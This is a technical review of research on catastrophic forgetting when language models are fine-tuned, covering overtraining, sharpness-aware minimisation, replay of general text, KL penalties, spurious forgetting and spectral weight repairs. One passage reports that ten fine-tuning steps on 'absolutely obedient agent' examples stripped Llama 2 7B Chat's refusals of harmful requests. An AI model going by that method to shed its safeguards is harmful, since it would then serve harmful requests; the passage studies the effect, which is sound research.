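The OLMo-1B checkpoints don't allow a clean test of this, because the learning rate fell throughout pretraining and so differed at each checkpoint. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, with the learning rate falling to zero by the end of every run.

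They first added a random number to each weight, without any further training. Random noise contains nothing for the model to learn, so the damage depends only on how sensitive the weights are. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights before pretraining, so that short and long runs received noise of the same strength. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise raised perplexity on web text. As pretraining got longer, perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose, and it began rising earlier when the noise was stronger.

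Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the length of pretraining, so the longer-trained models forgot more even though their weights moved no further. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, long pretraining eventually raised web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on four of six datasets. Perplexity need not rise if the best fine-tuning rate falls fast enough as pretraining gets longer. Otherwise, a lower rate protects old abilities but worsens performance on the new task.

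*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when it is fine-tuned on school mathematics. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that noise did more damage to models pretrained with Muon, a newer optimiser, than to models pretrained with AdamW, and that the gap grew with the amount of pretraining data. The Muon models started with a lower loss, however, and after short pretraining their loss could still be lower with the noise.

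Curvature explains some of this sensitivity, as the expansion of the loss in the first section suggests, but not all of it. Springer and colleagues found that for large changes to the weights, the loss rose well above what the curvature predicted. Watts and colleagues usually found that the loss rose less than predicted. The two groups used different small models and fine-tuning data, so either result may be specific to its set-up.

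### A mathematical model of overtraining

Springer and colleagues also proved that overtraining can occur in a very simple network. It has two layers, does nothing but multiply its input by two matrices, and learns a set of features one at a time, the strongest first. Let σₙ be the strength of the nth feature, d the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Learning the nth feature then changes the loss after noise by at least

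(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 can lower the loss after noise by as much as 3, but learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by at least 0.06. Before the network learns a feature, its weights for that feature are near zero in both layers, so noise in one layer is multiplied by almost nothing in the other. Learning the feature makes those weights larger, so the same noise changes the output more. Late in pretraining, only weak features are left to learn, and learning them increases the loss from noise more than it improves the fit.

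In the fine-tuning version, the new task uses the same features at different strengths. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the old task and 3 in the new one. Learning it in pretraining lowers the loss on the old task by 1² = 1, but fine-tuning then moves the learned strength to 3, which raises that loss by (3 − 1)² = 4. If the network had never learned the feature, the feature would add only 1 to the old task's loss after fine-tuning instead of 4, because in this model fine-tuning can't create a feature that pretraining left at zero.

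That last assumption is far from true of real language models, which can learn new things in fine-tuning. The proof that overtraining is inevitable also assumes that the new task depends on the weaker features much more than the old one did, and that there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty, overtraining sets in later, but the network learns the new task less well. The mathematics gives a possible mechanism but doesn't establish whether it operates in OLMo.

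### Tokens or the learning-rate schedule

A longer pretraining run usually also has a longer period at low learning rates. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that this period contributes more to a model's sensitivity than the number of tokens does. Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant. When the rate fell, both this sensitivity and forgetting after fine-tuning rose sharply.

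Their direct test did not support the argument. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and sensitivity developed similarly in both runs. They suspect that the runs were too short or that the different training data interfered. The experiments with small models don't settle the question either, because every run ended at a learning rate of zero and the longer runs spent more steps at low rates.

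Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at a range of learning rates. When two runs reached the same training loss, the one with the higher learning rate had usually lost more general ability. This suggests that limited capacity isn't the whole explanation, because both runs fitted the new data equally well with the same number of weights.

### Pretraining for a flatter loss

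If sensitive weights cause forgetting, pretraining that makes them less sensitive should reduce it. Watts and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε), for any change ε no longer than ρ

Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but a small change to the weights raises it by 0.02 at the first and a change of the same size raises it by 0.5 at the second. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them, whereas SAM favours the first. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation, because each step needs two gradient calculations instead of one.

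The researchers pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters with SAM and with AdamW, then fine-tuned them on code, mathematics, instructions and text about music. They compared forgetting between runs that had learned the new data equally well. Fine-tuning the 60-million-parameter models on code raised the loss on pretraining text by about 0.5 for the model pretrained with AdamW and about 0.1 for the one pretrained with SAM. SAM's advantage grew with longer pretraining. It also remained when the two models had the same loss before fine-tuning, so slower pretraining alone does not explain it.

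Two changes to AdamW that took less compute also helped. These were a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final period of falling rates, the latter of which fits the argument of Rofin and colleagues. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best model before fine-tuning, but lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best balance of learning and forgetting. Using SAM only while the rate was falling kept much of its benefit with about 10% more compute.

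For a larger test, the researchers took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The SAM version started slightly lower, averaging 42.9% on ten benchmarks to the AdamW version's 43.2%. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the SAM version's average fell 31% less than the AdamW version's. If the AdamW version had lost five points, the SAM version would have lost about three and a half. The reduction was 22% on a second mathematics dataset and 35% on instructions. The paper reports an improvement on all four datasets in its results section, but none on the music text in its conclusion.

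Another result from the same models shows that an average over ten tests can depend heavily on one of them. The researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, and the SAM version lost 40% less. The table gives scores before and after rounding, in per cent.

| Version | All ten tests | GSM8K | Other nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 43.2 → 38.9 | 44.0 → 21.6 | 43.1 → 40.8 |
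| SAM | 42.9 → 40.6 | 42.5 → 35.2 | 43.0 → 41.2 |

Most of SAM's advantage came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. On the other nine tests, the two versions ended only 0.4 points apart. The 31% figure uses the same ten-test average, so a single test could account for much of it too, especially since the fine-tuning data was also mathematical.

### Larger models

Nearly all of the direct evidence for overtraining comes from OLMo models with at most about a billion parameters. Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the turning point depends on this ratio, a 7B model would reach it at roughly 17 trillion tokens, but nobody has shown that it does.

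Some widely used models are not far below that ratio. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, forgot far more than OLMo 7B in the Trento researchers' experiments. Longer pretraining is another possible reason, besides the higher learning rate.

### Choosing a starting model

Someone who cannot change the pretraining can still compare several finished models. The comparison is more useful after a short trial of the planned fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change how the models rank. Each model needs testing at more than one learning rate, since a rate that suits one may damage another. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest rate that still teaches the new task properly.

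A high number of pretraining tokens is a poor reason to reject a model. Overtraining lowered OLMo-1B's performance by 2–3%, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the two models Tang and colleagues used, differed by almost ten points on MMLU before fine-tuning. A much stronger model will usually stay ahead even if it forgets somewhat more. Model families also differ in how readily they learn new material, which is another reason to run the trial.

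The developers of some models, including OLMo and SmolLM3, have published checkpoints from before the end of pretraining. A checkpoint from just before the learning rate was lowered may forget less when fine-tuned. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, which did better after SFT when their learning rate had never been lowered during pretraining. But an earlier checkpoint usually starts with lower scores and has no instruction training, so it's worth using only if it is ahead after the trial.

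A noise test is a quick way to compare checkpoints of the same model before fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues added tiny random changes to the weights, ten times for each batch of text, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the noise on about 4,000 pieces of text. This divergence closely tracked the curvature in a model small enough to calculate the curvature exactly. The test is harder to interpret across model families, because the same amount of noise can be large for one model's weights and small for another's.

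## Mixing general text into the training data

Replay means mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, so that every update also has to preserve the model's existing abilities. The old web pages in Öncel and colleagues' corpus may have had this effect by accident. Adding general text on purpose usually reduces forgetting a lot, even if the text isn't from the original pretraining corpus. Researchers disagree about how much is needed, partly because some measure loss on old text and others measure test scores.

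### A formula for the effect of replay

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned all the weights on one domain at a time, such as Wikipedia, court opinions or company emails. Each run had 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new text, and 0 to 5% of its training examples came from the pretraining corpus. They took the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss from each of the 1,500 runs and measured its loss on pretraining text.

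They fitted the same formula to each of 12 domains:

L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

- L₀ and L are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning.
- D is the number of different tokens in the new text.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture, from 0 to 1.
- A, B, E, α and β are positive constants, which differ between domains.

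A model forgets more when it is fine-tuned on more new text, because it takes longer to reach its lowest held-out loss. Larger models forget less. The constant B measures how much mixing in general text helps. For Wikipedia, B is 287, so making general text 1% of the training data has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the model's size, N, by 1 + 287 × 0.01 = 3.87. For a set of mathematics problems, B is 9,135, and the same share of general text is equivalent to multiplying N by about 92.

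The remaining constants for Wikipedia are A = 239, α = 0.53, β = 0.10 and E = 0.05. With 9 million tokens of Wikipedia text and the 41-million-parameter model, A × D^β is about 1,185 and N^α is about 10,830. Their ratio is 0.109, and adding E gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.159. Using 1% replay divides the ratio by 3.87^0.53, or 2.05, which lowers the predicted rise to 0.103.

Here are the formula's predictions for 9 million tokens of each kind of text:

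| New text | Parameters | Rise without replay | Rise with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 41 million | 0.159 | 0.103 |
| Wikipedia | 1.27 billion | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| Mathematics problems | 41 million | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.27 billion | 0.142 | 0.063 |

A rise of 1.10 in loss triples the perplexity, while a rise of 0.10 increases it by about a tenth. Using 1% replay makes a very large difference for the small model trained on mathematics. It makes hardly any for the large model trained on Wikipedia, because that model forgets little even without replay, and most of that forgetting comes from E, which replay doesn't reduce. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to their constant learning rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and so undid part of the benefit of having lowered it.

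The formula's average error is 0.49% of the loss, or 0.34% for Wikipedia. At a loss of 3, an error of 0.34% is about 0.01, which is roughly how much replay lowers the loss in the second row. The formula is therefore better at separating severe forgetting from mild forgetting than at comparing mild cases. But it extrapolates well. When fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it had an error of 0.83% on the larger models and datasets.

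The prediction for Wikipedia is far more optimistic than the result of the Trento study, in which Llama 1B's accuracy on MMLU fell to chance. But the Trento study used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate for the largest model here, and didn't stop training at the lowest held-out loss. It also measured accuracy on questions, which can fall without much change in the loss on web text.

### Six hundred thousand tokens of old text

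A 1% share is very little text. In one run, the model reached its lowest held-out loss after about 1,800 steps of 32 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. By then it had trained on only about 600,000 tokens from the pretraining corpus, and its held-out loss was about as low as without replay.

Bethune and colleagues also tested whether a trainer could reuse a small pool of pretraining text. They fine-tuned the smallest model on research papers with 1% replay, using pools of 32,000 to 3.2 million tokens. A very small pool was enough when there was little new text, because training was short. With a lot of new text, the model went through the pool many times and overfitted to it, so its loss on other pretraining text rose.

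Replay sometimes also improved predictions on the new domain. On 900,000 tokens of emails, held-out loss fell slightly as the share of pretraining text increased from zero, then rose as the share grew further. The best share depended on the domain, the amount of new text and the size of the model.

### Test scores recover less than loss

The Apple experiments don't show whether 1% also protects scores on general benchmarks. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both loss and scores in much larger models. They continued pretraining NVIDIA's Nemotron 12B and two sizes of Qwen3.5 on about 12 billion tokens. The table shows their results for German text. The last column averages the drops in knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability, counting any gain as zero.

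| Model | Share of general text | Loss on German | Rise in general loss | Drop in test scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| | 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0% | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| | 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| | 65% | 1.867 | 0.007 | 2.9 |

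In Qwen, 17% replay removed 92% of the rise in general loss but only about half of the drop in test scores, so the loss alone overstates how well replay preserved the model's general abilities.

One possible reason is that the researchers replayed Nemotron's pretraining data when training Qwen, because Alibaba has not released Qwen's own. Qwen could lower its loss on that text by learning it, without keeping the abilities it had before. But the choice of corpus can't be the whole explanation, because Nemotron showed a similar gap when the researchers replayed its own pretraining text. When that text made up 17% of the training data, the rise in Nemotron's general loss was 70% smaller than without replay, but the drop in its test scores was only 30% smaller.

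These results suggest that 1% is a poor default for anyone who cares about benchmark scores. They don't contradict the Apple formula, because Thede and colleagues tested no share below 10%, trained on hundreds of times more text, and used a high learning rate of 0.00012.

### Two ways to use the old text

Bethune and colleagues trained on the old text in the ordinary way, by predicting its next token. Marek and colleagues compared this with a KL penalty. Both versions add a second term to the loss:

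total loss = loss on new text + λ × replay loss

The number λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. At each position in the replay text, the two replay losses are

next-token loss = −ln q(x)

KL loss = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here x is the next token in the text, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The starting model assigns v the probability p(v), and the model being trained assigns it q(v).

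Suppose the starting model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "river" and 0.3 to "stream", but the replay text comes from another model's corpus and has "stream". The next-token loss pushes the probability of "stream" up from the first step, although the model hasn't forgotten anything yet. The KL loss starts at zero, rises only if the model's probabilities move away from 0.7 and 0.3, and then pushes them back.

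The difference nearly disappears if the starting model generates the replay text. It will generate "river" about 70% of the time and "stream" about 30%, so the pushes toward each word cancel out on average. They are still noisier than those from the KL loss, because training treats each generated token as the only right answer.

A model can also write its own replay examples when its pretraining data is unavailable. In a small demonstration, Marek and colleagues taught a 2-million-parameter model to add numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000. Ordinary training destroyed each earlier skill. When the model first wrote examples of its old tasks and then trained on them alongside examples of the new task, it kept all its skills.

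The main test used the 205-million-parameter model from the first section. The researchers had pretrained it on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then fine-tuned it for several epochs on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, with early stopping and a low learning rate of 0.00001. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but raised its loss on the web pages. The KL loss with λ = 10 caused the least forgetting, and it worked with both real and self-written replay text. The next-token loss caused only slightly more forgetting.

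### Teaching Llama a hardware language

An instruction-tuned model is harder to use as a source of replay text. Its developers usually train it only on the answers in a conversation, so it may be bad at writing the questions, and nobody knows which questions would cover everything it learned in pretraining. But when Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text, it generated text like that in a pretraining corpus, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

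They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and averaged its scores on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and the Challenge set of ARC. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average. The KL penalty almost completely prevented this drop, whether it was applied to text the model had written itself or to text from the corpus of OLMo 3, a different model. Next-token training on the OLMo 3 corpus caused more forgetting than using no replay.

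Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training forced Llama to learn a second new corpus as well as the Verilog. This fits the approximation in the first section, where the slope term g·Δ is close to zero only for text the model has already finished learning from. The slope isn't zero on another model's corpus, so training pushes the weights to move even before the model has forgotten anything. The KL penalty has zero slope at the starting model on any text.

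The Qwen results show that ordinary training on a substitute corpus isn't always harmful. Thede and colleagues used base models at least four times larger and batches of about 4 million tokens, which would average out much of the noise. Their models also forgot far more without replay, so replay had more forgetting to prevent. The Verilog result is a more relevant warning for anyone training an instruction-tuned model on a small new corpus.

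The Trento researchers computed their KL penalty on the new Wikipedia pages. Computing it on varied text written by the model would be an obvious improvement, but they didn't try that. In the Verilog experiment, all three general tests were multiple-choice, so they could have missed the damage to written replies that Joshi and colleagues found.

### Models with no room left

Replay can't protect everything if the model has no capacity for the new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters would hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes of information.

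They pretrained two models of this size mainly on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens in total). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on text each model had written itself. The model pretrained on less data learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the other could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English. Changing λ only changed how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost. In related runs with a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish even after 100 epochs.

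This comparison is a little unfair because the lightly trained model also had less English ability to lose. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss. The larger ones still forgot less.

This offers another explanation for the overtraining that Springer and colleagues reported, though Rofin and colleagues found that models that fit the new data equally well could forget different amounts. It's unclear how much capacity matters in practice, because Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is between the two extremes, and the experiment doesn't show at what ratio the problem starts. Among the small models studied, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than making the model larger did.

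### Faster training with replay

Low learning rates reduce forgetting but make training slow. In the small models, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss on Spanish was inversely proportional to the learning rate once the rate was low enough. If a rate of 0.00001 takes 10,000 steps, then 0.000001 takes about 100,000, and lowering the rate that far brings little further benefit.

With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate and still avoid most of the forgetting. Large steps on new text alone can move the model far from its old behaviour. Replay adds old text to every batch, and the gradient from the old text opposes changes that would worsen the model's predictions on that text.

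A higher learning rate can easily save more computation than the extra text adds. If it cuts a run from 10,000 steps to 1,000, and replay makes each batch a quarter larger (the default in most of these experiments), the run processes as much text as 1,250 ordinary steps, an eighth of the original amount. The only direct evidence for this comes from the 6-million-parameter models, so raising the learning rate of an 8-billion-parameter model tenfold without a trial would be rash.

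### Better results on the new task

Replay can also help a model learn the new material. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained models of 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens from a new domain. Before testing replay, they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for ordinary fine-tuning, so that replay wouldn't be compared with a weak baseline.

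The best share of replay lowered held-out loss in all three domains. Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much new data to reach the same loss for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Code, the domain least like the web text, tolerated the least replay.

The researchers suggest that replay helps because it slightly reduces instability at the start of fine-tuning and makes the model less likely to overfit a small dataset. The benefit depended on the new domain being rare in pretraining. When they moved 75% of the code data into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes made the loss worse. Wikipedia is common in pretraining corpora, so a trainer who adds replay to a Wikipedia run should do it to limit forgetting, without expecting the model to learn more.

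They also tested Llama 3.1 8B with substitute general text. Replay improved accuracy on a set of web-browsing tasks by up to 4.5% and on questions in Basque by up to 2%. These experiments measured only the new skills, so they don't show how much the models forgot.

### Putting the new text into pretraining

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual procedure by mixing the specialised text into pretraining and then fine-tuning on it again. The work comes from DatologyAI, which sells data services to companies that train models and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion that specialised data belongs in pretraining.

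The researchers pretrained models with the design of OLMo-1B on 200 billion tokens. Up to 5% of these came from one of three specialised collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs. The number of passes over the specialised text is

passes = T × δ / D

where T is the number of pretraining tokens, δ is the specialised share and D is the size of the collection. A 5% share of 200 billion tokens is 10 billion, or about 33 passes. Every model then trained on the specialised text alone until its loss on held-out text stopped falling. The table compares the best specialised mixtures with ordinary pretraining, after fine-tuning in both cases.

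| Domain | Reduction in held-out loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3B model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The last column shows how far early exposure made up for the model's smaller size. A figure above 100% means the 1-billion-parameter model beat an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, which happened only for proofs. Accuracy on related tests improved by up to 6 points in mathematics and 4 in music.

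The models with early exposure also forgot less. In the chemistry runs, they had a lower loss on general text after fine-tuning because they had already learned more chemistry beforehand and needed to change less. During pretraining, replacing up to 5% of the general text with chemistry text had hardly raised their loss on general text, but replacing 10% raised it noticeably.

Baek and colleagues then added 10% or 20% replay to the fine-tuning stage. With replay, the ordinary model learned music notation better, but still did worse than a model with early exposure and no replay. They conclude that replay is no substitute for early exposure. The comparison supports this for learning the new domain, which is what it measured, but doesn't show that early exposure protects general ability better than replay does.

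The economic argument is also weaker than it first appears. They calculate that pretraining a small specialised model becomes cheaper than fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter one once the model has processed about 1 trillion tokens in use. But they pretrained the larger model on only 200 billion tokens. Developers give away models pretrained on trillions of tokens, and a company would fine-tune one of those.

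For a few thousand Wikipedia pages, early exposure probably wouldn't work at all. Even a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token run requires 67 passes over 3 million tokens of music data. DatologyAI found that collections of 3 million and 30 million tokens brought less benefit in longer pretraining runs, and could make the final model worse. Adding the data only in the last 20 billion tokens, at a 1% share, solved this problem for the 30-million-token collection, but the 3-million-token one still overfitted badly.

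### What replay costs and where it falls short

If a share ρ of the training text is general, the model needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps to get through the same amount of new text. That is 1% more for a 1% share, 11% more for 10% and twice as many for 50%. Kotha and Liang consider this generally acceptable because computing power rarely limits fine-tuning. The KL version takes more computation because the starting model also has to process the replay text, and self-written replay takes additional computation to generate the text.

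If the trainer keeps the run the same length instead, the model learns less. In the German experiment, Qwen's loss on German fell from 2.164 to 1.793 without replay. The model achieved 99% of that improvement with 17% replay, 96% with 32%, and only 80% with 65%. Roughly doubling the length of the 65% run raised the figure to 95%.

Thede and colleagues tried to avoid choosing the share of old text in advance. At each step, their method scores a mixture of new and old passages. A new passage scores highly if the model predicts it much worse than a specialist model does, and an old one if the model predicts it much worse than it did at the start. The model then trains on the half with the highest scores. The share of old passages starts near zero and grows as the model forgets, reaching between 19% and 32% of the batch by the end of the runs.

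On legal text, the paper reports that the method caused 43% less forgetting, measured by loss, than a fixed 10% share. But the method used 21% replay on average, and it caused only 13% less forgetting than a fixed 20% share. On German with Nemotron, the method learned more than the run with 32% replay and forgot about the same amount. On Qwen, a fixed 17% share preserved test scores better than the method did. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

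The method also takes a lot of compute. It requires first training a separate model, the specialist, on the new text. Reading a passage takes about a third of the compute of training on it, so scoring twice as many passages as the model trains on adds about two-thirds to the compute for each step. Thede and colleagues found that a sequence of batches selected with the smaller Qwen3.5 4B worked about as well for training the 9B model as one selected with the 9B model itself.

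No method of selecting replay text helps preserve abilities that the text doesn't cover. In the Qwen runs, the selected replay protected factual knowledge well, but scores in reasoning and mathematics still fell by about six points. Replaying encyclopedia articles and news would probably do little to preserve a model's ability to write code, however large their share of the training data.

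## Restoring abilities that seemed lost

Replay helps only if it starts before the damage. When a finished model already scores worse than before, its owner needs to know whether fine-tuning erased the knowledge or the model has merely stopped using it. Llama 1B's below-chance scores after Wikipedia training were one sign that missing knowledge isn't always the whole explanation. The score alone can't settle this, but attempts to restore it can help:

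| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The score returns after training on an unrelated task | The fine-tuned model still had the ability |
| Retraining on some old questions also restores answers that those questions don't reveal | The model still had those answers |
| The score returns only when the model studies the missing facts again, and it learns them no faster than new ones | Fine-tuning erased the facts |
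| The score returns when someone adds the starting model's weights or outputs | Either reading is possible, because the ability may have come from the starting model |

### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines spurious forgetting as a drop in score without a matching loss of knowledge. The researchers trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays, universities and employers. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, and finally about 20,000 new ones.

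Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the final stage. To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took checkpoints from the run, trained each for one epoch on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the last one. A model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero.

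This retraining used half of the old questions, about 300,000, which is more than twice the 120,000 in the final stage. The recovery shows that the model still had the facts, but not that they were easy to bring back.

The researchers describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task. The sum isn't literal, since a model with all the knowledge but no alignment can score close to zero. Measurements of the weights fit this account. The first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, apparently undoing it. Later steps changed them along different directions, especially in the lowest layers. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to as much as 44%, while replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

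### A score that fell to zero and came back

Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on eight tasks in a row. The table shows the model's scores, in per cent, on three of them: judging whether central bankers favour higher or lower interest rates, judging the opinions in Chinese social media posts, and answering school science questions.

| After training on | Central-bank tone | Chinese opinions | Science |
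|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | 71.3 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
| Code completion | 37.1 | 44.1 | – |
| Science questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| Arithmetic, first set | 62.4 | 41.8 | 24.5 |
| Arithmetic, second set | 66.6 | 43.3 | 22.4 |
| Simplifying news articles | 56.4 | 45.9 | 23.9 |

After training on science questions, the model scored zero on the task about central bankers' language. Picking valid labels at random would score higher, so the model had probably stopped giving valid labels. The score recovered after training on arithmetic, which can't teach a model how central bankers talk, so the ability must have survived. The recovery is good evidence of this because the arithmetic stage used neither old examples nor the starting model. The science score never recovered. The model may have lost that ability, or the later tasks may not have restored the right way of answering.

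A smaller experiment used Llama 2 7B Chat, which at first refused every harmful request in the test. After ten training steps on ten examples of an "absolutely obedient agent", it didn't refuse 99.8% of them. Training it on ten harmful requests from outside the test, paired with refusals, cut that to 0.8%. This recovery is less convincing than the one after arithmetic. The model had written the refusals before the obedience training, refusing is easy to teach, and the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have passed.

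Other losses in the paper look more like erasure. Llama 3 8B Instruct learned ten batches of 1,000 facts, all through the same type of question. Its accuracy on the first batch fell from 99.8% to 82% after the second batch, 39% after the fifth and 21% after the tenth. Since the question format never changed, it is more likely that new facts gradually overwrote old ones.

### Facts hidden by a shared shift

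Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) observed both temporary and lasting losses in the same run in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, into two halves, and trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, with each group's answers drawn from a different half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the first group, so the facts that came back must have survived the initial collapse.

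An invented example shows how fine-tuning can hide a fact without erasing it. Suppose a model scores each possible answer and picks the highest, and the answers are divided into two halves. For a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, the right answer, Lisbon, scores 5, and the best answer in the other half, Oslo, scores 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every score in Oslo's half, Oslo rises to 6 and the model picks it. Lisbon still ranks first in its own half, and subtracting the added 4 points makes the model pick it again.

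The researchers removed the shift by subtracting the average change in the scores of the old facts. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, which they attribute to changes specific to each fact. The shift shrinks during training because the network rescales its internal activity to a fixed size, so a large shift leaves less room for the differences between people. The model needs those differences once it starts to learn the new facts individually.

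They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts, without replay. Recall of old facts collapsed, then recovered if the new facts were about invented people, but not if they linked real products to their manufacturers. The researchers suggest this is because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't undo it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

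Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, called singular components, each with a size called its singular value. Removing the largest component from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both experiments, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size did nothing.

Removing part of the change moves the model towards its starting weights, which may explain some of the recovery. The random pattern is an imperfect control because subtracting it doesn't move the model towards those weights. A comparison with earlier checkpoints is more informative. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited checkpoint with the same accuracy on the new ones, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training.

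### Spectral Unforgetting

The method in Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, also edits the change in the weights, but it keeps the largest components and discards the small ones. The idea is that a new skill produces a few large components, while training on small random batches leaves noise spread over many small ones. For each weight matrix, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the change, Δ.
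2. Split Δ into its singular components and find the median singular value.
3. Discard every component below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.858 times the median.
4. Add the remaining components to the starting weights.

If the singular values are 9, 4, 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the median is 1.2 and the threshold is 3.4, so the method keeps only the first two components. In one matrix from Llama-3.2-3B, it kept 30 of 3,072 components. It needs no training data and took at most three minutes per model.

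The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and ran nine general tests on each resulting model. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. The table compares the method with a plain average of the starting and fine-tuned weights, and with FAPM, which reverses 90% of the changes to individual weights. Figures are averages in per cent.

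| Repair | Lost points recovered | Gains on general tests kept | Score on the new task kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Unforgetting | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| Plain average | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| FAPM | 86.9 | −6.2 | 77.8 |

Spectral Unforgetting had the best balance, but the plain average recovered nearly as much of what the models had lost. Averaging halves every component, so these results are only weak evidence that the damage is mainly in the small ones. Palit and colleagues located it in the largest. The two groups may disagree because they used different kinds of fine-tuning data, or both edits may help partly because they move the weights back toward their original values. It would be useful to test both edits on the same model.

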